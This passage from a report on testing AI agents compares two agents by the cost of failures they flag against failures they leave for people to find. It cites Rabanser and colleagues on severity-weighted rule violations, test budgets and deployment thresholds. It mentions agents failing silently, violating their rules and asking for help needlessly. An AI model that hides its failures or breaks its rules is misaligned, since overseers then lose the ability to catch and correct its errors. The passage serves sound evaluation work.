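| Total cost of flags and unflagged failures | $6,550 | $8,750 |

Agent B has the steeper curve, but it flags most of its failures and leaves far fewer for people to discover than agent A does. It costs more overall because the failures it misses are expensive. If tighter permissions cut the average cost of a missed failure to $100, agent B's total would fall to $3,750, well below agent A's. Agent B would then be the better choice, even though its curve is steeper and it asks for help needlessly more than twice as often.

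An average can hide a rare disaster, so the report should also list the worst failures individually. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason. They weight violations of an agent's rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity, and count only the worst one in each task.

Testing on this scale is expensive. Five levels with 100 tasks each and five runs per task come to 2,500 runs before the tester adds any faults, and the hardest tasks take the longest. A company could save money by using fewer tasks far from the boundary and more tasks close to it.

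How well an agent needs to score in testing depends on how the company will use it. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who reviews its work, yet unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from trial to real use. They also recommend repeating the tests, because databases, tools and data formats change even when the model stays the same.
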